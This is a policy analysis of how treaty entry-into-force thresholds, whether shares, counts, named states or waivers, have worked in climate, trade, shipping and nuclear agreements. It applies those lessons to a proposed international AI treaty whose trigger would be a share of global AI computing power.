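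According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks, Russia was part of a loose alliance that included Japan, Canada and Australia and rejected a package most other groups had accepted. The talks ran on into Saturday morning. UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), a draft decision dated that Saturday, gives Russia a cap of 33 million tonnes of carbon a year for five years. A footnote describes the new figure as correcting an error. Another version of the draft has 25 million tonnes, but the Indian magazine Frontline reported that Russia had doubled its quota, which fits the higher number.

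The extra 16 million tonnes a year of forest credits were probably worth less to Russia than they sound. Its emissions had fallen by roughly a third since 1990, after the Soviet economy collapsed, and its Kyoto target was the 1990 level, so it already had far more allowances than it needed. More credits would help only if Russia could sell the surplus, and the United States, which would have been the largest buyer, had left.

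Russia also gained in its negotiations to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which required the European Union's agreement. In April 2004 the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called Kyoto a "big, valuable card" in these talks. A month later the EU and Russia signed a deal. The EU dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). European Sources Online records that Russia also got until 2007 to open its telecoms market and until 2013 to reform the fees it charged foreign airlines for flying over its territory.

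President Putin came close to confirming a bargain with the EU. "The EU has met us halfway in talks over the WTO," he said, adding that this was bound to improve Russia's attitude to Kyoto (DW, *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO*, 2004). But he also said that the two issues were not linked, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia’s WTO bid*. Wallis later reported for Reuters that Russia agreed to ratify only in exchange for the trade deal.

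The timing supports Wallis, and so does the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*, which reports that Russia's economics ministry wanted to use the protocol as a bargaining chip. But bargaining doesn't explain all of the delay, because Russian climate experts had advised against ratification only a week before the deal, arguing that the treaty was scientifically unsound and would harm growth. The EU may also have been ready to give way on some trade issues anyway.

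Russia's gain was useful but limited. It still needed similar agreements with other WTO members, including the United States and China, and did not join until 2012. The terms the EU got in return were also rather loose. Vadim Novikov, a Moscow economist quoted by VOA, was surprised that Russia did not have to ratify Kyoto immediately. Russia ratified it six months later.

A share threshold therefore worked better than a list of named states would have when the United States refused to ratify. If Article 25 had named the United States, Kyoto would never have taken effect. But under the threshold, Russia gained bargaining power without doing anything, because the United States had withdrawn.

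### Choosing the percentage

Kyoto's emissions table shows how negotiators could have required particular states to ratify without naming them. With a threshold of 65 percent of the emissions listed, a country would have needed more than 35 percent to block the treaty alone, and only the United States had that much. With a threshold of 83 percent, more than 17 percent would have been enough, so only the United States and Russia would each have had a veto. That threshold would have had the same effect as requiring those two countries by name.

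A share threshold can make one state's ratification indispensable only by doing the same for every state with a larger share. No percentage could have made Russia indispensable from the start without also making the United States indispensable, whereas a list can name any country. But a share threshold does not give vetoes to states with a tiny share, unlike the test-ban treaty's neutral criterion, possession of a reactor, which gave Colombia the same veto as the United States.

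The Information Technology Agreement set a percentage too high to reach without particular members. Its participants agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, semiconductors, telecoms equipment and similar goods. The WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996) committed them to go ahead if participants with "approximately 90 per cent" of world trade in these products had accepted by 1 April 1997. The original group already accounted for well over 80 percent.

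Tang, a WTO official, explains the high threshold in the presentation *Information Technology Agreement (ITA)*. WTO rules obliged participants to extend their tariff cuts to every WTO member, so a country that stayed out could export to them duty-free and keep its own tariffs. The 90 percent threshold limited how much trade could benefit in this way. It also meant that the agreement could take effect only if the countries staying out had no more than about 10 percent of trade. In 1996 the European Union had 31 percent of world exports of these products, the United States 20 percent and Japan 15 percent, so on export figures the agreement needed all three. The next largest exporter, Singapore, had 7 percent, which was below the 10 percent limit.

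All three had helped negotiate the agreement, so the high threshold was fairly safe. Participants came to account for about 93 percent of the trade, according to the Irish parliament's record, Oireachtas (1997), and made their first tariff cuts on 1 July 1997.

The Ballast Water Management Convention requires ships to treat ballast water, which they carry for stability and which can spread invasive species. To enter into force, it needed at least 30 states to join, together holding at least 35 percent of world merchant tonnage. That share was low enough that no single country could block it. At one stage 44 states had joined, but they held only 32.89 percent of the tonnage, according to the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. The convention met its conditions in September 2016, more than twelve years after its adoption. A low percentage prevents one state from blocking a treaty, but it doesn't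 help much when many states are slow to join.

Finland's accession raised the ballast water convention's total to 35.1441 percent of the world fleet (IMO, 2016), just over the required 35 percent, though Finland itself had only about 0.14 percent (Chambers, *Finnish ballast water convention approval to trigger global ratification*). Finland could not have demanded concessions for ratifying, as Russia did with the Kyoto Protocol, because plenty of other countries could have supplied the missing fraction.

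### Choosing the quantity

The United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2016) kept Kyoto's two numbers but changed what the percentage measured. To enter into force, it required 55 parties that accounted for an estimated 55 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions, whereas Kyoto had counted only industrialised countries' carbon dioxide. China therefore had no weight in Kyoto's percentage, although it ratified in 2002. In the official figures for Paris, China accounted for about 20 percent of emissions and the United States for about 18 percent.

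China and the United States could not have blocked the Paris Agreement even together, because their combined 38 percent of emissions was less than the 45 percent needed. But if both had stayed out, the remaining states would have exceeded the 55 percent threshold by only 7 percentage points. Russia, with 7.5 percent of emissions, would then have held a veto, as it had with the Kyoto Protocol. It did not join the Paris Agreement until 2019.

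On 3 September 2016, in Hangzhou, Presidents Obama and Xi jointly submitted their countries' ratifications of the Paris Agreement to the UN Secretary-General. Before that, the countries that had ratified accounted for only about 1 percent of world emissions. Ratifications by the European Union and some of its member states then took the total past the threshold for entry into force, as NDTV (2016) reported. By 5 October, 72 countries with 56.75 percent of emissions had ratified, according to EDF's *Paris Agreement enters into force in record time* (2016). The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, though governments had originally expected this to happen by 2020.

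The threshold probably had little to do with this speed. Each country chooses its own emissions target under the Paris Agreement, so ratifying committed governments to much less than a binding limit would have, and Obama joined without asking the Senate. He also had a deadline, since the United States elected his successor four days after the agreement took effect, and once it was in force a party had to wait three years before giving a year's notice of withdrawal. The joint deposit is still good evidence that Washington and Beijing can arrange to commit themselves together without a clause that requires both to ratify.

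Shipping treaties with tonnage thresholds count each ship towards the country where it is registered, and many owners register their ships abroad for lower taxes or lighter rules. Liberia has the world's second-largest fleet by this measure, according to gCaptain. A tonnage threshold therefore gives a lot of weight to a country that may own few of the ships and build none of them. Owners can also change the shares by re-registering ships elsewhere, even if no government has changed its position. Drafters who wanted to use shares of computing power in an AI treaty would similarly have to decide whether to count chips towards the country where they are located or the country whose companies control them.

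### The baseline year and the data

A country's share also depends on the year that the drafters pick. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used 1986, the year before its adoption. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, it would take effect on 1 January 1989 if 11 states or regional organisations, representing at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986, had ratified by then. Enough had ratified, so it took effect that day. Because the year was fixed and already past, no country could increase its share by using more of the chemicals while it decided whether to ratify.

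Kyoto's baseline was seven years old at adoption and badly out of date for Russia, whose emissions had fallen by about a third. If the table had reflected that fall and nothing else had changed, Russia's share would have dropped from 17.4 to about 12 percent, and every other country's share would have risen because the total would have been smaller. The United States would have had 38 percent, and its withdrawal would have left a margin of under 7 percentage points. Even with Australia in the treaty, Russia would still have had a veto, and its position would have been weaker only because Japan and Germany would each have had one too.

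The Information Technology Agreement used the latest figures available when its participants met to decide. China had 2 percent of world exports of the products in 1996, so the agreement could start without it. By 2010 China had 27 percent, according to Tang, and the same clause would have required it to join. When shares change this fast, a threshold based on a fixed year can leave out a state that has since become essential, and one based on current data can give another state a veto before the treaty enters into force.

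The Paris Agreement calculated each party's share of emissions from the most recent figures that party had reported by the day of adoption. China's figures were from 2005 and the United States' were from 2013, so the official list understated China's share.

A threshold based on shares also requires data from states, and a state's weight can depend on whether it has filed a report. Kyoto's table included only the 34 industrialised countries that had submitted their first national reports by 11 December 1997. It left out emissions and absorption from forests and land use because countries had reported them in different ways. Ukraine was not in the table, so its ratification in April 2004 added nothing to the percentage. This did not change the outcome, because Ukraine would have needed higher emissions than Russia's to close the gap.

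The definition of a share can determine whether a state has a veto. The ministers' declaration on information technology left it to the WTO's secretariat to calculate the percentage, but did not define "world trade" as exports, imports or both. Japan had 15 percent of exports but only 7 percent of imports, so it had a veto if only exports counted, but not if only imports did. Counting both together would have given Japan about 11 percent, barely enough for a veto.

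If the total fell "somewhat short" of 90 percent, the participants could take into account how many countries had joined and would decide for themselves whether the conditions had been met. A country with 11 percent could not be sure that its refusal would stop the agreement, so it had less bargaining power. The vague wording also gave each participant less protection, because the others might decide to go ahead at 85 percent.

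### Adding a count

The minimum number of states did not affect when Kyoto entered into force, because governments met it two and a half years before they met the emissions share. The ballast water convention also had more than enough states before it had enough tonnage. A minimum number does prevent a few large states from bringing a global treaty into force by themselves. The United States, Russia and Canada could have met Kyoto's emissions share on their own, with 56.8 percent together.

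Besides ratification by 15 states with 40 percent of world tonnage, the ship recycling convention required those states to have recycling capacity equal to at least 3 percent of their combined tonnage, according to Seatrade Maritime (2023). Almost all ship recycling takes place in Bangladesh, China, India, Pakistan and Türkiye, according to the IMO, so in practice some of these five had to join. Without the capacity condition, the convention could have entered into force among states that had ships to scrap but no recycling yards.

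Under this condition, the more ships the ratifying states have, the more recycling capacity they need. With 40 percent of the world fleet, they needed capacity equal to 1.2 percent of that fleet. Liberia's accession helped raise their share to 45.81 percent, according to the figures in Bureau Veritas' *Entry Into force of IMO Hong Kong ship recycling Convention* (2023), and the capacity they needed rose to about 1.4 percent. If a large registry had joined at the wrong moment, the ratifying states could therefore have fallen short of a capacity requirement they had already met. In June 2023, Bangladesh supplied the missing capacity and Liberia the missing tonnage, and the convention took effect two years later.

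## A threshold based on shares of computing power

Under a compute-weighted threshold, an AI treaty would take effect once the states that had ratified it together held a set percentage of the world's AI computing power. Most of that power comes from specialised chips in large data centres, so in principle officials could count it much as they count shipping tonnage.

No published treaty proposal appears to make entry into force depend on the ratifying states' share of computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most use computing thresholds to decide which models governments would regulate or ban, based on the amount of computation used in training. The suggested limits range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A threshold based on shares of computing power would only determine when the treaty starts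 and would not limit training.

A sample clause might read:

1. This treaty enters into force 90 days after at least 20 states, together holding at least 91 percent of the world's AI computing power, have deposited their instruments of ratification.
2. A state's share is the computing power of the AI chips on its territory, measured in H100-equivalents, as a percentage of the world total.
3. The secretariat publishes a table of shares when the treaty opens for signature, and revises it every six months until the treaty enters into force.

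The percentage, the definition of a state's share and the date of the table can each change which states are able to block the treaty.

### What to count

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100, so a chip four times as fast counts as four. The measure ignores memory and software, which also affect a chip's usefulness, but ChinaTalk knows of no better one.

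China's share depends heavily on the unit used. China received about 18 percent of the world's AI chips between 2022 and June 2026, but less than 10 percent of their combined computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays data from the research group Epoch AI. Chinese chips are slower on average, so counting chips instead of computing power would nearly double China's weight in the clause. China's share is about 11 percent when measured by the electricity the chips use, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, though that figure comes from a different Epoch dataset.

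Drafters would also have to decide which state each chip counts toward. Oracle, an American company, has a data centre in Batam, Indonesia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lists it among sites that probably have Chinese tenants. Its chips would count toward Indonesia by location, the United States by owner and probably China by user. If the clause counted chips by place of manufacture, most would probably count toward Taiwan.

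Place of manufacture is the easiest of these to rule out. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Taiwan cannot deposit a ratification with the United Nations, so the states that can would together hold too small a share to meet any sensible threshold.

Counting computing power by who uses it would come closest to measuring who can train powerful models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their computing power in other countries. A US rule of November 2026 already applies a test of this kind, requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies with a Chinese ultimate parent access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing power. But data centres' customers change. Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese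 company Tencent in early November, after American officials raised concerns. Data centres also rarely disclose their customers, as the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out in iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções* (2026).

The remaining options are to count chips by location or by ownership. Amazon has data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so its chips there would add to those two countries' shares if counted by location and to the United States' share if counted by ownership. The US government could order Amazon to switch the chips off, but the Emirati government could send police into the data centres on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, also distinguish the state where a firm is headquartered from the state where it operates, and warn that neither link "alone establishes government control".

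Location seems the better choice because it matches the treaty's duties. Inspectors need permission from the state where the chips are, and that state can most easily cut off the power. However, using location makes the shares sensitive to local events. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and infrastructure at a third site in Bahrain, according to Freedom Bunker's *Fueling Next Wave Of Innovation* (2026). Under the sample clause, a larger attack could lower a country's share at the next revision.

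### What percentage would require both powers

Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 percent. The estimates come from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which sorts clusters by location and cautions that their users may be elsewhere. As an example, suppose the shares are 75 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China and 10 percent for all other countries.

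With the Paris Agreement's threshold of 55 percent, the United States would meet the share condition alone, while all the other states together, with only 25 percent, could not. The treaty could therefore start without China if enough small states joined to reach the required number of ratifications, but it could not start without the United States. The threshold would have the same effect as a clause that named the United States but not China. The Senate would be voting on a treaty that might bind the United States without its main rival, the outcome that supporters of a named-state condition most want to avoid.

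The threshold must be above 85 percent to make China's ratification necessary as well. Between 85 and 90 percent, ratification by both the United States and China is necessary, and together they would meet the share condition. Above 90 percent, the other states can block the treaty if they all stay out.

If China and a third state each have 8 percent, the threshold must be above 92 percent to make China necessary, and any such threshold makes the third state necessary too. With a threshold of 93 percent, the United States, China and the third state would together have 91 percent and would still need 2 points from smaller holders.

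The newest figures are less favourable than the first example. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including Chinese-made chips. All other states together have about 18 percent. The threshold would have to be above 90 percent to make China's ratification necessary, but any threshold above 82 percent would already let the other states block the treaty as a group.

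| Shares: United States / China / everyone else | The US can block above | China can block above | Everyone else together can block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 / 15 / 10 (close to the May 2025 estimates) | 25% | 85% | 90% |
| 75 / 8 / 17, with one state holding 8 of the 17 (invented) | 25% | 92% | 83% |
| 72 / 10 / 18 (chips supplied since 2022) | 28% | 90% | 82% |
| 80 / 12 / 8 (invented count by owner or user) | 20% | 88% | 92% |

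A share threshold can require ratification by both the United States and China, and be met by those two alone, only if China has more computing power than all the smaller holders combined. This was true in the 2025 estimates but not in the newest ones. The sample clause therefore sets the threshold at 91 percent. The United States and China together hold 82 percent, so states holding another 9 percent, half of the remaining share, would also have to ratify.

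A threshold of 91 percent might suit the drafters, since they want countries with large data centres inside the treaty anyway. But it gives the smaller holders a collective veto, and a few of them could use it to bargain for chips or money. It also leaves little room for error in estimating countries' shares. If China's true share were 8.9 percent, the threshold would no longer require its ratification.

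The fall in China's share from 15 to 10 percent may not be a real decline, because the 2025 figure is based on known clusters at one moment, while the newer one is based on several years of deliveries, added up from customs and production data. The American share seems to be growing. According to Banyan Hill's account of the Epoch data, the United States received 60 to 63 percent of new computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

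Counting computing power by owner or user would probably shift the shares back toward the United States and China. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that figure excludes all other American owners. Suppose that 8 of the other states' 18 percentage points are in American-owned data centres and that Chinese companies rent another 2. The shares become 80 percent for the United States, 12 for China and 8 for the other states, as in the table's last row, and a 90 percent threshold has the same effect as a clause naming the United States and China. However, states would argue longer over who owns and uses the computing power.

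### Why drafters might still prefer shares

A list of names can go out of date, but a table of shares could be revised to include new AI powers. If another country built data centres on a huge scale while the treaty waited for ratifications, its share would rise, and above 9 percent the sample clause would give it a veto over the treaty's entry into force. Under a list written in 2026, the treaty could start without that country unless the negotiators reopened the list.

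The clause also names no state. India objected in 1996 partly because other governments had put it on a list to press it to join, and a formula that applies equally to every state might cause less offence. The benefit would be small here, because anyone can look up the American and Chinese shares and see that a threshold of 91 percent is meant to require both countries to ratify.

A more practical advantage is that the treaty could enter into force even if states with up to 9 percent of the world's computing power stayed out, whichever states they were. With a list of ten required states, a single refusal would stop it.

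Drafters who like the neutral wording but not the collective veto could set a minimum for each state instead. The treaty would require ratification by every state with, say, at least 8 percent of the world's AI computing power. Under the newest estimates, that would cover only the United States and China, unless one other country held nearly half of the remaining 18 percent. This is a named-state condition that identifies the states by a fixed criterion. It would adapt to new powers without giving the smaller holders a joint veto, though a state just above the minimum could avoid the requirement by moving some chips abroad.

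### Chips that nobody declares

Official figures for shipping tonnage come from public registers, but no such register exists for AI chips, and some owners have good reason to hide their chips. Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling into China, one from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one from the Chinese resale market, and found that they largely overlapped. The combined estimate is between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

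Whether China has a veto could depend on counting its smuggled chips. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, it had about 2 million. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be about 12 percent, enough to block the treaty at a threshold of 91 percent. If nobody counted the smuggled chips, its share would fall to about 8 percent and the treaty could enter into force without China. The low and high estimates of smuggling would put China's share between 9.5 and 17 percent.

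Rented computing adds to the uncertainty. ChinaTalk put China's total, including what it rents abroad, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 16 percent of Stanford HAI's figure for the world total. It got almost the same number by adding up the supply of chips and by working back from the computing that Chinese models need, but it is confident in the answer only to within an order of magnitude. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because China publishes little about them.

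Governments' trade records also conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Ownership can be just as hard to establish. Megaspeed is reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, says it has a web of owners who may have ties to China. If the clause counted by owner, officials would have to determine who owns Megaspeed before they could assign its $4.6 billion of hardware to a country.

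A state could also misreport on purpose, claiming more chips than it had to gain a veto or declaring fewer so that it could train models in secret. A treaty could discourage both by using the same declarations for inspections. If a state declared 2 million H100-equivalents and inspectors later found only 1 million, it would have to explain where the rest had gone. If it hid half of its chips, its ratification would count for less, and it would be in breach if inspectors found the hidden chips after the treaty took effect.

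These incentives would not always balance. A government with a secret programme would probably accept less weight in the entry-into-force clause, because the clause matters only once. China would face a more awkward choice, because declaring its smuggled chips would secure its veto but also help American investigators trace the smugglers.

### A register of chips

A chip register could fix much of this, and AI chips are easier to register than most goods because few companies make them. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Their sales records give a fairly good world total. Following each chip after its sale is harder, and would require a serial number and a report from the owner whenever the chip changed hands or crossed a border.

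Older chips would matter less each year. World computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued and the register covered every new chip, chips made before the register began would account for at most 30 percent of the total after one year and 9 percent after two. After two years, a 25 percent error in the estimate for older chips would shift the total by about 2 percent, which could still matter for a state very close to the threshold.

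*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses location verification, which lets regulators check where a chip is. They can do this by measuring how quickly the chip answers a signal from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within a 2-millisecond round trip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. This method would easily show that a chip sold to Malaysia was in Beijing, but not whether it was in Singapore or across the narrow strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, which has some of the largest data centres that Chinese companies use.

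The register would also have to exist before the treaty enters into force, because the clause needs its figures to determine when that happens. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, however, parties have until 120 days after entry into force to hand over their registers. Scher and colleagues list other ways to find chips, including supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence, and governments could use most of these earlier. But China makes some of its own chips, so a register compiled without its help would be incomplete for the country whose share matters most.

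Negotiators could avoid the measurement problem by agreeing on a table of shares and attaching it to the treaty, as the Kyoto conference did with emissions. The figures would not have to be exact, provided that every government accepted them. But governments would bargain over the figures, knowing which ones gave them a veto. Once the United States and China had agreed that the treaty could not enter into force without both of them, naming them would be simpler, and a table listing their shares as 72 and 10 percent would add little.

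### Choosing the date

A fixed table would soon be out of date. At the recent rate of growth, the chips that existed when governments signed would be less than a tenth of the world total two years later, so the treaty's entry into force might depend on which countries held a small, ageing part of the stock. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports slower growth for new sales, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but that is still far faster than any change in shipping fleets or national emissions.

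A table that the secretariat keeps revising has a different problem: states could increase their weight by buying chips. With a threshold of 91 percent, a country that had no AI chips would need to add about 1.7 million H100-equivalents to Stanford HAI's total of 17.1 million to gain a veto. That would cost roughly $53 billion at 2025 prices for H100s, and newer chips provide the same computing power for less. A rich state could afford this if it could get the chips, and it would also gain useful data centres.

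Governments already want more computing power for other reasons. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have little time to pull ahead. A threshold based on shares of computing power could give governments another reason to build more, which would be perverse in a treaty meant to slow AI down.

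The United States would also have considerable control over other countries' shares. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. ChinaTalk reports that before the rule, ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the US Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the order was equal to about 6.5 percent of Stanford HAI's world total. By approving or refusing such orders, American officials could raise or lower the shares of those three countries, or of China if the clause counted chips by the user's country. China would be very unlikely to accept a formula that the United States could adjust in this way.

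Forecasts for China differ widely. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Europe 2031 nevertheless assumes that China's share of the world's computing power will rise to around 15 percent by 2031, with 5 percent for Europe and 11 percent for other countries outside the United States. Any threshold above 85 percent would then require China's ratification. If China's share fell to 5 percent instead, the threshold would have to be above 95 percent to require it, and every other state with more than 5 percent would also have a veto.

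A fixed table therefore seems safer, because states cannot gain a veto by buying computing power after signing or lose one through export licensing. But a fixed table cannot adjust to new AI powers, and that ability was the main reason to prefer shares to names. As a compromise, drafters could replace the table once, after three years, if the treaty had not yet taken effect. This would limit manipulation but not prevent it, since states would know the date of the second count.

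### When a small share is enough

A threshold based on computing power assumes that a state's share reflects its importance to the treaty, and the evidence for that is weak. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would by itself mean a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, in which Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, cuts that lead roughly in half, to about six and a half months. A treaty that entered into force without China because China had only 10 percent of computing power would leave out a country that could catch up in about half a year.

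Much smaller holders could also break the ban. An H100 can carry out about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, and a training run might achieve half of that. At this rate, 100,000 H100s would need about four months for a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap in MIRI's draft. Those chips would be 0.6 percent of the world total given by Stanford HAI. If improvements in algorithms continued to cut the computing needed to a third each year, then two years later 11,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time.

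A threshold would have to be above 99.4 percent to require ratification by a state with 0.6 percent of the world's computing power, which would be unworkable because dozens of countries might then have vetoes. A list that names only the United States and China would also let the treaty enter into force without such a state, so this objection is not a reason to prefer naming states. Both kinds of clause depend on the treaty's members to deal with small holdouts later, through export controls and pressure. But better algorithms undermine the idea that a high percentage provides safety by itself. A treaty whose parties held 91 percent of the world's computing power would still leave the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s outside it.

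### Taiwan's position

A clause based on location would give Taiwan some weight for the chips in its data centres, but Taiwan could not use that weight. When the UN Secretary-General acts as depositary, he follows the General Assembly's practice, and in 1971 the Assembly recognised the People's Republic as the only lawful representative of China. In 2007 the Secretary-General refused the document Taiwan submitted to join the UN convention on discrimination against women. Taiwan's legislature later passed a law to apply the convention at home.

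If Taiwan's chips stayed in the world total but no ratification could ever cover them, they would count as a permanent refusal. With 3 percent of the total in Taiwan, for example, the other states' margin under the sample clause would fall from 9 percent to 6, so a state with 7 percent would gain a veto. Counting the chips toward China's share would fix the calculation, but Taiwan would object, and Beijing has no power to inspect or switch off data centres there. The simplest solution is to leave Taiwan's chips out of the total.

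World Trade Atlas notes that a widely used set of trade data includes Taiwan's exports in a group called "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified). In 2024 that group was the largest exporter of integrated circuits, with 23.9 percent of the total. A secretariat that relied on such data would have no separate entry for Taiwan, the world's most important producer of AI chips.

Leaving Taiwan out of the total would fix the percentage but would not bind TSMC. A possible model is the founding agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which is open to any state or "separate customs territory" with full autonomy over its foreign trade. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. The wording describes what its government controls and avoids the question of whether it is a state. The WTO's Director-General keeps the agreement's records,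 so Taiwan did not need the UN to accept its accession document.

Taiwan has been included in a share threshold before. It was an original participant in the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, under the same long name and five years before it joined the WTO, so its trade could count toward the 90 percent condition. An AI treaty could likewise admit any "separate customs territory" that has full control over the manufacture and export of AI chips. The depositary would have to be someone other than the UN Secretary-General, perhaps the director of the treaty's own agency.

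Beijing accepted the WTO arrangement partly because of the order of events. In 1992, members of the WTO's predecessor reached an understanding that China would join before Taiwan, and it joined three weeks earlier. An AI treaty could follow the same order and accept Taiwan's document only after China had deposited its own. That would make the wording easier for Beijing to accept, but it would also let China keep TSMC outside the treaty by withholding its own ratification.

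China might still refuse, because a treaty with inspections and possible military enforcement looks much more like an agreement between states than a tariff schedule does. A more modest option would follow the convention on tuna and similar fish in the western and central Pacific, which lets a "fishing entity" agree to its rules in a separate document given to the government of New Zealand. Taiwan did this in 2004, after the convention had taken effect, and both Taiwan and China now take part in its commission. A "chip-producing entity" could accept an AI treaty's export rules and inspections in the same way, although its document would not count toward entry into force.

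Drafters who copied the WTO's wording would also have to state that chips in Hong Kong and Macao count toward China's share, because both are under Chinese sovereignty but are separate WTO members. Otherwise, Beijing might be able to bring in three parties where the United States brought in one.

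## Ways to keep one holdout from blocking a treaty

If a treaty names the United States and China, or gives each of them a blocking share, either can keep it from entering into force by refusing to ratify. Governments have found several ways around a holdout in other treaties. Some would suit an AI treaty, but others would remove the assurance that justifies the condition, that neither country has to halt its AI development while the other remains free to continue.

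### Waivers

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, signed in 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. CIL's *Tlatelolco Treaty*, a page from the Centre for International Law in Singapore, reproduces Article 28, which sets the conditions for entry into force. Every state in the region had to ratify the treaty, and outside powers that had nuclear weapons or controlled territory in the region had to ratify protocols to it. But any signatory could waive these requirements for itself, and the treaty then took effect for that state without waiting for the others to ratify.

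Because of the waiver, the treaty took effect for its first members in April 1968, and by January 1989 it was in force for 23 states, according to Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*. Governments did not meet the full condition until October 2002, when Cuba ratified.

A state could also ratify a treaty but decline to waive its entry-into-force conditions, so that the treaty does not bind that state until they are met. Koplow (2017), in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, a law article on repairing the test-ban treaty's entry clause, describes how Brazil and Chile did this with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. Argentina had signed but not ratified. In 1994 the three countries coordinated to waive the remaining conditions.

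Under a similar clause in an AI treaty, the United States could ratify without a waiver and not be bound until China ratified. Canada and the United Kingdom could meanwhile waive the condition and bring the treaty into force between themselves. Neither the United States nor China would lose the condition's protection, because each state can waive it only for itself.

A waiver's main weakness is that it does little to bring in the holdouts. Argentina, Brazil and Chile took 27 years to join, which would be too long for an AI treaty. The early members would also need working institutions. Tlatelolco's depositary had to call a meeting to set up the treaty's agency once eleven states were bound. The draft by Scher and colleagues would need a similar rule, since its council initially has only American and Chinese members.

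Koplow reports that a waiver of this kind attracted substantial interest during the test-ban negotiations. If the negotiators had adopted it, the states that wanted a test ban could have brought one into force among themselves, with inspections, and India could not have blocked it.

### Thresholds that fall over time

A treaty can also relax its condition for everyone after a set period. The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 first required ratification by a minimum number of producing governments, holding 60 percent of the producers' votes, and a minimum number of importing governments, accounting for 60 percent of imports. If they missed the deadline, the agreement could start provisionally with fewer governments and thresholds of 50 percent. If they missed those thresholds too, the governments that had ratified could meet and decide whether to start the agreement among themselves.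 They eventually did, and it took effect in December 2011.

Slightly lowering the share of named states that must ratify may not be enough. During the test-ban talks, the United States proposed requiring ratification by only 95 percent of the states on a list, according to Koplow. For the 44 states in the treaty's Annex 2, that would mean 42 ratifications, but only 35 of the 44 have ratified.

A falling threshold can also give a state a reason to wait. Suppose the payoffs in the earlier six-state example are yearly, and the treaty requires all six states to ratify during the first three years but any five after that. If all six ratify at once, each gets 8 a year. A state that holds out gets nothing for three years and then 15 a year as the only outsider. Holding out gives the state more in total if it expects the treaty to last more than about six and a half years, counting the first three.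 If the ban works only when all six abstain, the outsider gains nothing by waiting, but the other five lose 10 a year each.

Suppose a treaty names only the United States and China, and after three years requires ratification by either one instead of both. A United States that had ratified early would then be bound without China. It could withdraw its ratification before the deadline, as Russia did with the test ban, but the early ratification would have achieved little. Drafters could avoid this by letting the treaty take effect under the looser requirement only with the consent of every named state that had already ratified. The clause would work much like Tlatelolco's waiver.

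### Conferences that can only encourage

The test-ban treaty has no waiver, but Article XIV provides for conferences of the states that have ratified it. According to the *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), from the test-ban organisation in Vienna (CTBTO), these states meet if the treaty is not in force three years after it opened for signature. They decide by consensus which measures "consistent with international law" to use to speed up ratification.

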